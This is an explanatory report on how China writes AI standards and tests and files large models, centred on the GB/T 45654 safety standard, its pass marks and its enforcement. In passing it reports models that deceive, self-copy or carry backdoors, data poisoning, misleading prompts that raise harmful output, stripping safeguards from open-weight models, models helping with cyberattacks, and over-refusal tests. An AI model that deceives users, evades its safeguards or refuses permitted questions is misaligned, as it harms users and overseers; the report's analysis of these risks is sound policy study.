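# Standards, safety testing and certification for large AI models in China

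## How China sets AI standards and checks that they are met

China governs large AI models (general-purpose models with very many parameters, such as the language models behind chatbots) partly through law and partly through technical standards. A technical standard is a document that fixes terms, requirements or test methods, so that developers and inspectors measure the same property in the same way. State-backed committees write most of China's AI standards, companies send engineers to those committees, and state institutes test products against the standards. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*), used throughout this work, covers both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm). Here, "safety" means both unless only protection from attack is at issue.

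Dong Jian, a director at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) and a main drafter of the national plan for AI standards, gave two reasons for setting them in an interview published by 环球网, *事关人工智能产业标准化建设 最新指南发布!专家解读*. He said that standards keep order in an industry and set the threshold for entering its market, and that safety rules draw technical red lines.

### Kinds of standard and their legal force

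The Standardization Law, which China's legislature revised in 2017, classifies standards by who issues them and whether they are mandatory. Only mandatory national standards, which have the code GB, bind everyone. They may cover only matters such as health, the safety of people and property, national security and the environment, and nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails to meet them. GB 45438, on labels for AI-generated content, is a mandatory standard. Another is being prepared for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. In a notice, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) told ministries to draft or revise 29 mandatory standards, the first of which sets basic safety requirements for applications of agents (国家标准委, 2026).

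Recommended national standards have the code GB/T, and companies may ignore them unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. For example, GB/T 45288.2-2025 sets out metrics and methods for testing large models. Siemens was the only foreign company to help write it, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, which follows standards work in China for European standards bodies.

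Ministries issue industry standards for their own sectors, and these too are voluntary. In November 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approved a batch of 274, as 钛媒体's *工信部批准《人工智能 关键基础技术 具身智能数据生成系统技术要求》等274项行业标准* reported. The standard named in the headline covers systems that generate training data for robots; 92 of the batch are for electronics and 65 for telecommunications. Provincial and some city governments issue local standards (code DB), which apply only in their territory. Jiangsu province has its own plan for AI standards. Industry associations issue group standards (code T/) for their members and anyone else who chooses to adopt them. A group standard can lead to a national one. SESEC traces a national project on measuring how mature companies are in their use of AI, which began in October 2025, to an association standard from January 2025.

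Committees also publish national guidance documents, coded GB/Z, mostly where a technology is moving too fast for firm requirements. The market regulator approved 16 of these in April 2026, the first on grading how intelligent an AI device is (市场监管总局, *关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告*, 2026). Experts on the drafting committee told SESEC that such documents may later become recommended or even mandatory standards. Newspapers do not always distinguish guidance documents from standards. 陈 (2026), in *工信部：将加速“人工智能+”系列标准落地工业、交通、医疗*, wrote of seven new "national standards" on how AI agents connect to one another. 马, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counted eight and identified them as GB/Z documents.

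Companies can be held to voluntary standards in several ways. A regulator can use one to assess them. GB/T 45654, on the safety of generative AI services, is formally a recommendation, as the "T" indicates, but a provider that has to file its service with the internet regulator follows it anyway. A buyer can write a standard into a contract. Under the Standardization Law, a company that publicly declares which standard its product follows must meet that standard. A company's real exposure therefore depends more on how regulators and customers use a standard than on whether it is labelled GB/T.

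### Testing, evaluation, filing, certification and accreditation

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public in China may face five kinds of check, and passing one does not imply passing another.

To test a chatbot, engineers from the company or a laboratory ask it a set of questions, record the answers and count those that contain any of the listed safety risks. If 30 out of 1,000 sampled answers do, the qualified rate (the share of sampled outputs with none of those risks) is 97%. The test measures this rate but does not establish whether it is high enough.

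Evaluation compares a model's measurements with a threshold, a grading scale or other models' results. CESI runs an evaluation scheme for large models called LMBench. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), a slide deck from July 2025, describes methods including objective tests, comparisons between models, human ratings and expert review. By then, CESI had evaluated models for ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, and had drawn up a whitelist of general models to support state-owned enterprises. No law requires a chatbot company to seek a place on that list. But CESI also helps Sinopec and State Grid choose their base models, so a company that hopes to sell to such customers has a commercial reason to take part.

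Filing (备案) is a legal requirement. Before launch, a company must submit a safety assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. If its chatbot only calls a model that another company has already filed, a lighter procedure called registration (登记) applies instead. CESI counted 401 generative models that had gone through CAC's procedure by June 2025, more than 70% of them industry-specific.

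Certification is a third party's written confirmation that a product, service or management system meets stated requirements. The company might hire a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Because this is a management system standard rather than a product standard, the auditor examines how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risk and keeps records, and does not have to test the chatbot. The company must still file its chatbot if it has this certificate, and it can complete filing without one.

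Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certification body is competent to do its work. The accreditor examines that organisation's staff, methods and independence. When the company advertises a report from an accredited laboratory, "accredited" therefore refers to the laboratory, not the chatbot. ISO/IEC 42006, which CESI listed as a draft in 2025, is an international standard specifically for auditors of AI management systems.

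### Who does what

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees both standards and certification through two bodies inside it. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) opens projects for national standards, assigns them to ministries and technical committees, and approves and numbers the results. Under SAC's 2026 notice on mandatory standards, for example, the ministries were to organise the drafting, public consultation and technical review, and SAC reminded them to keep to the timetable. The Certification and Accreditation Administration (CNCA) licenses and supervises certification bodies, which cannot operate without its approval. The China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS) accredits certification bodies, which attests to their competence.

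Two regulators shape what the AI standards contain. CAC is responsible for online content and runs the filing system for generative AI services. MIIT is responsible for industrial policy, leads work on standards for the AI industry and issues industry standards in its own name.

The drafting falls to technical committees, of which three matter most for large models:

| Committee | Formal place | Main work on AI |
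|---|---|---|
| TC260 | National committee on cybersecurity, under SAC and with guidance from CAC | Safety of generative AI, identification of AI-generated content |
| TC28/SC42 | AI subcommittee of the national committee on information technology | Terms, models and algorithms, trustworthiness, management, applications |
| MIIT/TC1 | MIIT's own committee on AI standards | Industry standards for AI technologies and products |

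SAC set up TC28/SC42 in March 2020 as the Chinese counterpart of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI. More than 400 people attended its standards week in December 2025. The committee's work deliberately overlaps with that of MIIT/TC1. According to CESI's slides, both cover machine learning, computer vision and speech, as well as early studies for multimodal models and agents. A General Working Group on AI standardisation plans the whole system and coordinates who writes which standards, to keep the national standards consistent with one another.

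Two state institutes with ties to MIIT provide the committees' secretariats. CESI does this for TC28/SC42 and TC260, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) does it for MIIT/TC1, where CESI is a vice-chair. Both institutes also draft standards and test products against them.

The documents on connecting AI agents show how these parts work together. CESI led the drafting, with Huawei, Tsinghua University and about thirty other organisations, according to 马. In December 2025 SESEC still listed the documents as under development; SAMR and SAC had approved them by late June 2026. At a press conference that month, the MIIT official Fan Bin said that more than 100 experts had helped write the documents, that the consultation had drawn over 600 comments, and that more than 50 companies were already trying the documents out, according to 陈. Half a year from draft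 to approval is quick for a national document, and was possible partly because one institute can run a committee's secretariat, lead the writing and then test the products. This arrangement also leaves little separation between the people who set a requirement and those who judge whether a company has met it.

### The national plan of 2024

Most of these bodies work from MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, dated 5 June 2024. MIIT issued the guidelines with the office of the Party's cyberspace commission (the same organisation as CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission and SAC. SESEC calls them the main guiding document for TC28/SC42.

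MIIT begins from a picture of the AI industry in four layers. The basic layer holds computing power, algorithms and data. Above it come the frameworks, meaning the software tools with which developers build models, then the models themselves, and at the top the applications. The standards system does not copy these layers one for one but has seven parts:

- **Basic general standards** cover terminology, reference architecture, testing and evaluation, management and sustainability. Standards for AI management systems belong here.
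- **Basic support** covers data services, chips, sensors, computing equipment, computing centres and system software.
- **Key technologies** has twelve fields, from machine learning to robots with AI. Large models are one, with standards planned for technical requirements, evaluation metrics, the maturity of services and the assessment of generated content.
- **Intelligent products and services** runs from smart vehicles to digital humans and platforms that rent out access to models.
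- **New-style industrialisation**, a slogan of Chinese industrial policy, stands for AI in manufacturing, from design to the running of factories.
- **Industry applications** takes in cities, farming, energy, finance, health care, education and transport, among other fields.
- **Safety and governance** comes last.

The previous plan, from 2020, did not include large models, at least not as a field of their own. CESI's slides show the diagrams from both plans side by side. The older one still includes quantum and brain-like computing, and its last part is titled "Security/Ethics".

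MIIT set three targets for 2026: Chinese bodies would write more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies would help spread and apply standards, and China would help write at least 20 international standards. The January 2024 draft, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also set a minimum share of technology projects that should produce a standard, but MIIT left this goal out of the final text.

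Safety is not among the four guiding principles, which are innovation, application, cooperation within the industry and openness to the world. MIIT describes the safety standards as an assurance for the industry's development. Only two of the fifty fields in MIIT's diagram deal with safety and governance, but both are broad. The safety and security field covers the whole life cycle of a system: data, algorithms and models, networks, management, testing, safety labels and the marking of generated content. The governance field adds robustness, reliability, traceability, fairness, explainability and the ethical review of AI projects.

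Much of the rest serves industrial policy, and some of it is meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. CESI's slides describe work on making Chinese hardware and software compatible as a response to the "monopoly" of Nvidia chips and the American frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch. Yang Lei of CESI told the December 2025 meeting that China was moving from an "open-loop" AI ecosystem, which relied on foreign chips, models and test methods, to a "closed-loop" one with domestic versions of all three. On this view, a Chinese test for large models is valuable even where a foreign test would work equally well.

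### From a target of 50 to a count of nearly 200

On 26 August 2026, MIIT's vice minister Xin Guobin told a press conference in Beijing that China had produced nearly 200 key AI standards, as Xinhua reported in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the plan's target of 50, which was for *new* national and industry standards. The English report says China has formulated nearly 200 "so far", which suggests a running total that includes work from before the plan.

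Xin did not break down the nearly 200 standards by type or legal force, or define "key". 新华社's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026) uses the verb 成功研制, "successfully developed", which is not the usual word for publishing a standard. A fuller account, *工信部：我国已经有近200项人工智能关键标准成功研制* (孙 and 杨, 2026), gives the number under the heading of governance, next to trials of ethics review in several cities, but does not limit it to standards on safety or ethics. The count therefore certainly covers AI standards that MIIT regards as important and complete, but it is unclear whether these include guidance documents and group standards.

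Earlier figures from the drafting committees give some sense of scale, although they count plans.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | More than 50 | Target for new national and industry standards by 2026 (MIIT) |
| July 2025 | 280 | Standards in the national AI framework: 83 national, 197 industry (SESEC) |
| December 2025 | 344 | The same framework half a year later: 136 national, 208 industry (SESEC) |
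| August 2026 | Nearly 200 | "Key" standards successfully developed, type unstated (新华社) |

If MIIT drew its figure of nearly 200 from the framework of 344 planned standards, somewhat more than half were ready by the summer of 2026. That share depends considerably on whether guidance documents count as standards. Of the eight further projects that TC28/SC42's group on models and algorithms had under way in December 2025, five were guidance documents (GB/Z) and three were recommended standards. China has very probably still met the target of 50, since only about a quarter of the nearly 200 would need to be national or industry standards from after June 2024. Standards do not have to be binding to count toward the target, and the figure does not measure how many companies apply them.

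The reports of Xin's press conference contain no figure for the second target, the 1,000 companies. MIIT was still working towards it in the summer, when Fan Bin announced campaigns to get companies to apply the main AI standards and said that the work of putting a standard into practice begins when it is published.

SAMR announced in November 2026 that China was leading the preparation of 78 international AI standards, according to 王 (2026), in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*. MIIT's third target was only to participate in 20, so China has passed it by a wide margin. The 78 are standards in preparation, though, and 49 of them deal with applications in fields such as smart cities and manufacturing. SESEC counted eleven Chinese-led projects in the international committee on AI itself at the end of 2025, six of them published.

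### TC260's safety framework beside MIIT's plan

In September 2024, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), with an English version, to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's diplomatic programme on AI. The framework is neither a law nor a standard, and it sets no pass-or-fail requirements. It separates risks inherent in the technology, such as flaws in models and data, from risks in its use, and matches them with countermeasures. Version 2.0 followed a year later. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it gives specific technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as a roadmap for future standards and found in it a growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control over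 AI. To turn the framework into standards, TC260 released a draft AI safety standards system for comment in January 2025. The draft maps the safety standards that exist and those still to be written.

TC260's map gives more detail on the safety field in the seventh part of MIIT's plan. The two documents do not compete, since CAC helped to issue the plan and also guides TC260. According to CESI, TC260 handles the safety of generative AI and the identification of its output, while TC28 handles trustworthiness and management. In practice their work overlaps. CESI's LMBench, which belongs to the TC28 side, has a safety benchmark that checks legal compliance, alignment with approved values and privacy, all of which are also relevant to TC260's work. TC28/SC42 has published its own standard, GB/T 46347-2025, for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk. In December 2025 its group on trustworthy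 AI took up a proposal, drafted mainly by engineers from Alibaba Cloud, for a national standard on managing the risks of generative AI. Many of the experts present wanted it published urgently, ahead of the international standard on the same topic.

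## The safety standard for generative AI services and the filing test

GB/T 45654-2025 affects large-model companies more directly than any other standard TC260 has written, because a provider works through it before filing a public chatbot with CAC. SAMR and SAC issued it in April 2025 as a recommended national standard, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET has translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). CESI is listed first among the drafting organisations. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are also listed, so some of the companies that have to pass the test helped to write it.

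### Who has to file

The legal duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. CAC and six other central regulators issued them on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and they came into force that August. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning those that can sway opinion or move people to act together. Chatbots open to everyone generally count. Their providers must carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, calls these duties the core regulatory requirements for such products. Article 17 leaves the content of the assessment to other state rules. The standard sets the minimum number of test questions, the risks they should cover, the sample sizes and the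 pass marks, and the provider writes the questions itself.

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can therefore run an unfiled model for its own staff, and a start-up that serves only customers abroad does not have to file.

### Training data

A provider first checks its data sources, each of which is one domain name, one data supplier or one open-source dataset. Before collecting from a source, the provider assesses a random sample, and it may not collect there if more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy" (违法不良). It repeats the check on the data it has collected and drops any source above 5%. The limit applies to whole sources, so a forum at 5.1% is dropped along with all its harmless posts. The standard does not set the size of these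 samples. An assessor later rereads at least 10% of the provider's records but does not have to take new samples from the sources.

The provider then filters the remaining data using keywords, classification models or human spot checks. To test the result, people review at least 4,000 random items of each type of data (text, images, audio, video), and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software also checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The threshold for human review is presumably lower because people notice risks that keywords miss. At a 96% pass rate, a corpus of a billion documents would still contain 40 million with a listed risk.

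A provider must use several sources for each language and each type of data. If it uses data from outside mainland China, including data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, it must combine that data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio.

A companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day and covers record-keeping in more detail. Providers note the web address of material from the internet, keep contracts with suppliers and label each training batch so that they can trace its content. If they train on another model's output, they record which service and version produced it and check it for false information. GB/T 45652 also recommends checks for poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples to degrade a model or make it err on particular inputs, but assessors treat these checks as optional. The standard does require every source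 to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as text in one language. If a source were a single domain name, no language could have more than 100 sources, and no broad crawl of the web would comply. The rule is workable only if "source" means something larger, such as a whole dataset.

On copyright, the provider needs a written policy, a named person in charge and a channel for complaints, and it must not infringe anyone's rights. The assessor interviews the person in charge, reads the policy and asks the service test questions. Only the companion standard also requires the assessor to sample at least 1,000 items of training data and look for evidence that the provider screened them for infringement.

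A provider needs a person's consent or another legal basis to use their personal data for training, and consent must be separate if the data is sensitive. CSET's English translation has "and" where the Chinese original has "or" (或者), which makes the rule look stricter than it is. The assessor randomly samples at least 4,000 items from all the training data and checks whether the provider had a legal basis for using any personal information in them.

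The last part of the data chapter deals with annotators, the people who label examples or judge answers for training. The provider must train and test them, and nobody may review their own work. Annotators redo a batch of ordinary annotations if a spot check finds errors, and the provider discards the batch if the check finds illegal content. A reviewer must approve every annotation meant to make the model safer. Another companion standard, GB/T 45674, covers annotation.

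### The model and the running service

During training, the provider must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of their quality. It must also audit the software it builds on and regularly check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The training system must be separate from the system that serves users. The provider must also take "technical measures" to improve accuracy and usefulness, and the assessor checks that its technical plan includes some, but there is no pass mark for either quality.

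The rules for operating a service resemble consumer protection rules. The provider tells users what the service is for, its limits and what personal information it collects. If it trains on what users type, they must be able to switch this off easily, for example within four clicks of the main screen. A service suitable for minors lets guardians limit how long minors spend on it. The provider also screens what users enter, suspends those who repeatedly enter illegal content, handles complaints and employs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Models that run on a phone or another device need their own safety module, with a keyword list that updates when the device is online.

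For most of these clauses, the assessor reads policies, logs and training records, or looks at the service's interface. Only a few require the assessor to measure what the data contain or how the model behaves.

### The 31 risk types

Appendix A of the standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups. The last column of the table below gives the minimum number of test questions that a provider must prepare for each type.

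| Group | Types | Examples | Questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; harming the national image; promoting terrorism; pornography; false and harmful information | 50 |
| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 50 |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets; unfair competition | 20 |
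| A.4 Violations of others' rights | 7 | Endangering physical or mental health; defamation; invading privacy | 20 |
| A.5 Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in, for example, medical information or counselling | 20 |

In the data rules, "illegal or unhealthy" content means the 29 types in the first four groups. The drafters took much of the list from Article 4 of the Interim Measures, splitting it into separate items and often keeping its wording. The list is therefore based more on what Chinese law forbids than on a study of how language models fail.

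A single risk of any type makes an answer unqualified. An answer that praises a terrorist attack counts the same as one that stereotypes old people or leaks a trade secret. No type specifically covers help with weapons or malicious software, or a model that deceives its users. Such answers may fall under a broader type, such as "other content prohibited by laws", but the provider does not have to write any questions about them.

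In its note on the May 2024 draft of the standard, CSET judged that the text mainly served to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech and defamation as well as criticism of the Party. The list of 31 types alone supports this reading only moderately, since just three directly concern the state, its image and its unity, and many others would be familiar to regulators elsewhere. The tests support it more strongly, since 850 of the 1,130 questions required by the minimums in the table belong to the first two groups. The provider's list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords also has to cover only those two groups, with at least 200 words for each type in the first and 100 for each in the second.

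### The tests step by step

Appendix B describes how to assess each clause. To assess the model's answers, the provider first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering every language the service supports and every medium it produces. After meeting the minimum for each type, it can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. It also writes the rules for deciding whether an answer contains a given risk, and updates the bank at least once a month.

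It then asks the model randomly chosen questions and calculates the qualified rate, which here means the share of answers that contain none of the 31 risks. People mark one sample of answers, and software such as keyword filters or classification models marks another. The qualified rate must be at least 90% in both samples.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
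| Safety of answers, marked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% qualified |
| Safety of answers, marked by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% qualified |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The qualified rate applies to the model's raw output. A note in GB/T 45654 defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. If the model writes a forbidden answer and a filter deletes it before the user sees it, the answer still counts against the model. Users of the finished service should therefore see fewer unsafe answers than the rate implies, as long as the filters work. Anyone who runs the same model without those filters gets the raw output.

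A model that refused every question would have a nearly perfect qualified rate, because a refusal rarely contains any of the risks. The two refusal tests address this by using one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The first set covers all 17 types of discrimination and of political and other forbidden content. The second covers China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each topic, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding every mention of Chinese politics. The second test measures only whether the model answers, so a wrong or one-sided reply counts the same as a good one. Providers of specialised models may leave topics outside their field out of the second set, but must then add them to the first.

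The 90% figure is in the main text of the standard. The bank sizes, sample sizes and two refusal rates are in Appendix B, which is formally "for reference", so a provider could in principle use another method to show that its model meets the requirements in the main text.

### Sampling error and rare harms

A sample of 1,000 questions cannot distinguish between models close to the pass mark. Suppose a model gives a qualified answer to each question independently with probability *p*. The number of qualified answers then follows a binomial distribution with mean 1,000*p* and standard deviation √(1,000*p*(1 − *p*)). The model passes if it gives 900 or more qualified answers.

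A model whose true rate is 89% has a mean score of 890, with a standard deviation of 9.9. The passing score of 900 is only about one standard deviation above the mean, so the model would pass about 17% of the time. A model whose true rate is 91% has a mean score of 910, with a standard deviation of 9.0, and would fail by scoring 899 or less about 12% of the time.

The second sample lowers both models' chances of passing. If people and software marked separate samples and applied the same judgement, the model at 89% would pass both only about 3% of the time, while the model at 91% would fail at least one about 23% of the time. But the standard does not limit the number of attempts. With fresh questions each time, the weaker model has a slightly better than even chance of passing the human-marked test at least once in four tries. With a sample of 10,000, a model at 89% would pass less than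 once in a thousand attempts.

The choice of questions probably affects the result more than chance does. The provider writes the question bank, the marking rules and the keyword list, and may train the classification model that marks the second sample. The standard does not require questions that try to trick the model into misbehaving, and it does not forbid providers from training the model on the test questions. A model that scores 95% on easy questions may be less safe than one that scores 91% on hard ones, so two companies' scores are comparable only if both used the same question bank and the same markers.

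An overall rate can also hide a complete failure on one subject. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk type with 50 questions, such as ethnic hatred, makes up 2.5%. A model that answered all of those unsafely and the rest safely would score around 97.5% and pass comfortably. If it instead failed only a type with 20 questions, such as invasion of privacy, it would lose one percentage point.

Rare, severe harms are even harder to detect. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers. There is about a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 answers would include no such case, and a single case would lower the qualified rate by only 0.1 percentage points. In a service that gives a million answers a day, the same model would produce about 100 dangerous answers, which the filters would have to catch. Even a perfect score on 1,000 answers would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer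 than about 3 in 1,000 are unsafe. To assess these dangers, testers would have to search for them deliberately and count them separately from minor faults.

### From the provincial office to CAC

Guangzhou's city government describes the filing procedure in a guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A company reports to its provincial cyberspace office and receives the filing form. It then carries out its own assessment and assembles the documents: the form, the assessment report, the service agreement and privacy policy, the annotation rules, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. It also describes its algorithm, training data and content moderation.

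The company gives officials two kinds of test account, one with its moderation layer switched on and one without. Officials can use the second to question the model directly, in keeping with the rule that the qualified rate applies to raw output.

The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If it finds faults, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office passes the file to CAC, which reviews the documents again and runs its own technical evaluation before issuing a filing number. A company that fails at this stage has to restart the filing. The model faces up to three rounds of tests, by the company, the province and CAC. GB/T 45654 is written for the company's own tests, and regulators use it as a reference, so they can use other questions. Officials also help companies through the process. GMT8 Press' *The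 average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) describes one-on-one guidance in Beijing, where filing took two months on average by February 2026.

Registration is simpler and applies to applications that call a model already on file. The local cyberspace office handles it, and the company does not submit an assessment report. In both cases, the application must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. CAC repeated this requirement in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

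The filing procedure makes a recommended standard a condition of launch in practice. A company cannot file without annotation rules, a keyword list, test questions and an assessment report, and the standard specifies what each should contain. The standard's introduction lists support for filing as one of its purposes. A company could try to persuade the provincial office to accept a different method, but would risk delay for little gain.

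The number of filed services has grown quickly. The end-of-2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the 2024 figures are calculated from the additions it reports for 2025. The August figures come from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October figures come from CAC's notice.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
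|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446). Registrations rose even faster, with 224 in September and October alone, as more companies built applications on models that others had filed. CAC's notice includes only successful filings and registrations, not the number of applications or refusals, so the share of models that fail is unknown.

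### What changed from the 2024 document

Before the national standard, providers used TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 under the same main title, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024). It was linked to filing more explicitly than the national standard is. Providers were to assess themselves against its ninth chapter and submit the report when they filed. The 31 risk types, the 5% limit on data sources and the pass marks for answers and refusals come from this document.

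The 2025 standard omits several requirements that were in TC260-003. A company that builds on someone else's base model no longer has to choose one that is already on file, so the standard no longer prevents it from adapting an unfiled open-source model and filing the resulting service itself. Providers also no longer have to assess whether their supply of chips and software is secure, a requirement that CSET had singled out as a notable addition in 2024. The new text also drops the ban on training on information that Chinese law requires networks to block, and the requirement that providers steer conversations towards "positive" content.

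The standard also omits TC260-003's instruction to providers to watch for the most serious risks: AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of generative AI to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons. No test accompanied this instruction, so its removal does not change any provider's score. But the standard does not mention these dangers anywhere, even though TC260 gave more attention to loss of control in its governance framework later in 2025.

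Some rules became looser or simpler. The 2024 document required providers to act against any user who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day; providers now set and publish their own limits. The 2024 document also required three samples of answers, checked by people, keywords and classification models; now only two are required. Three responsible managers no longer have to sign the assessment, though the law still requires providers to carry it out.

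The main additions are the search for backdoors, the rules for models on phones and other devices, and, most importantly, the assessment methods. Appendix B now lists, for every clause, what to inspect, what result to expect and when to record a failure. In 2024 a provider could declare that it partly met the requirements, explain why it had failed a clause and promise to improve. The new text allows only two results for each clause, compliant or non-compliant, so an outsider can check a self-assessment more easily.

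### Enforcement at launch and afterwards

In its note on the final text, CSET mentioned the rules on personal data and copyright in training data, then doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models. The evidence so far suggests that regulators do enforce the duty to undergo an assessment, but it is much less certain whether they can enforce the detailed rules behind it.

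解石坡 and 赵攀 report that in July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the necessary permits. Three years later, the first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses of AI dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That total covers non-compliant products in general, not specifically services that failed GB/T 45654.

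新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes two companies that the regulator punished for not carrying out the required safety assessment. A company in Sichuan offered chat and image generation through a small program inside the messaging app WeChat, and had also failed to label the output as AI-generated. The authorities ordered the program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed users' questions to several large models. The local office warned it and ordered it to correct the fault and discipline those responsible. Both companies had missed a step that an official can check from outside, and neither case depended on whether a data source exceeded the 5% limit or whether the people in a training set had consented.

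Checks on services that have already been approved are more informative on this point. During 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security had local police inspect models and services that were already filed or registered. It published its conclusions in December, as 每经网 reported in *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau found that most operators had concentrated on reducing their models' wrong outputs and lacked verifiable control over what happened to outputs and data. Some companies bought security equipment without using it and announced policies without carrying them out. The bureau wrote that filing "is an entry procedure, not proof of safety", and reminded companies that call someone else's filed model that they must still assess their own service.

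These findings largely support CSET's doubt. A provider can prepare convincing policies and records for the filing, and much of Appendix B consists of checking such papers. The inspections also show that the state checks providers again after launch, and the bureau warned that if a company cannot prove it followed a policy, that policy may count as evidence against the company. 每经网's report does not give the number of inspections or penalties, so the risk to a careless provider is hard to estimate.

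The standard is also weak on new versions of a model. After an important update, the provider itself must repeat the safety assessment, but the standard does not define "important" or require a new filing. In September and October 2026, CAC recorded a change to the details of only one of the more than 1,100 services on file. Companies surely updated far more models than that in those two months, so most updates seem to go ahead on the provider's own assessment, without a new public entry in CAC's records.

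## How approved models do in outside tests

Providers write their own questions for the filing test, so a pass means more if outside testers get similar results. State institutes, universities and non-profit groups have tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which must file the public chatbots they offer in China. The models mostly avoid forbidden content when the questions are plain and in Chinese. But two of the most capable models did not refuse to help with cyberattacks, which the official list of risks does not include as a separate type.

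### Filed services and downloadable models

A filed service combines a model with the provider's filters, keyword list and monitoring staff. Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and train it further. The filing rules cover the service but not the publication of weights.

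Downloaded models keep some protection, because the filing test scores a model's raw output, which gives companies a reason to train the model itself to avoid forbidden answers. But users can undo that training. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version of its guidance on AI risks, notes that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, likewise wrote in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust these are.

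Most of the outside tests are of open-weight models, which anyone in the world can download. These models may behave differently from the filed chatbots that Chinese companies offer to users.

### Forbidden content

*JailBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used questions based on the official risk list and found that small Chinese open-weight models from 2024 gave fewer harmful answers than foreign models to plain questions, but had no such advantage on questions meant to mislead them. The state institute CAICT found a similar weakness in a Chinese reasoning model, which it did not name. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), in the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, attempts to induce harmful output from that model raised the rate of such output by 200%. Since GB/T 45654 does not require misleading questions, a company can pass the filing test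 without correcting this weakness.

Results also vary by language. CAISI found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, about as much as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In the filing test, good results in Chinese can make up for worse ones in English, because the pass mark applies to the whole sample.

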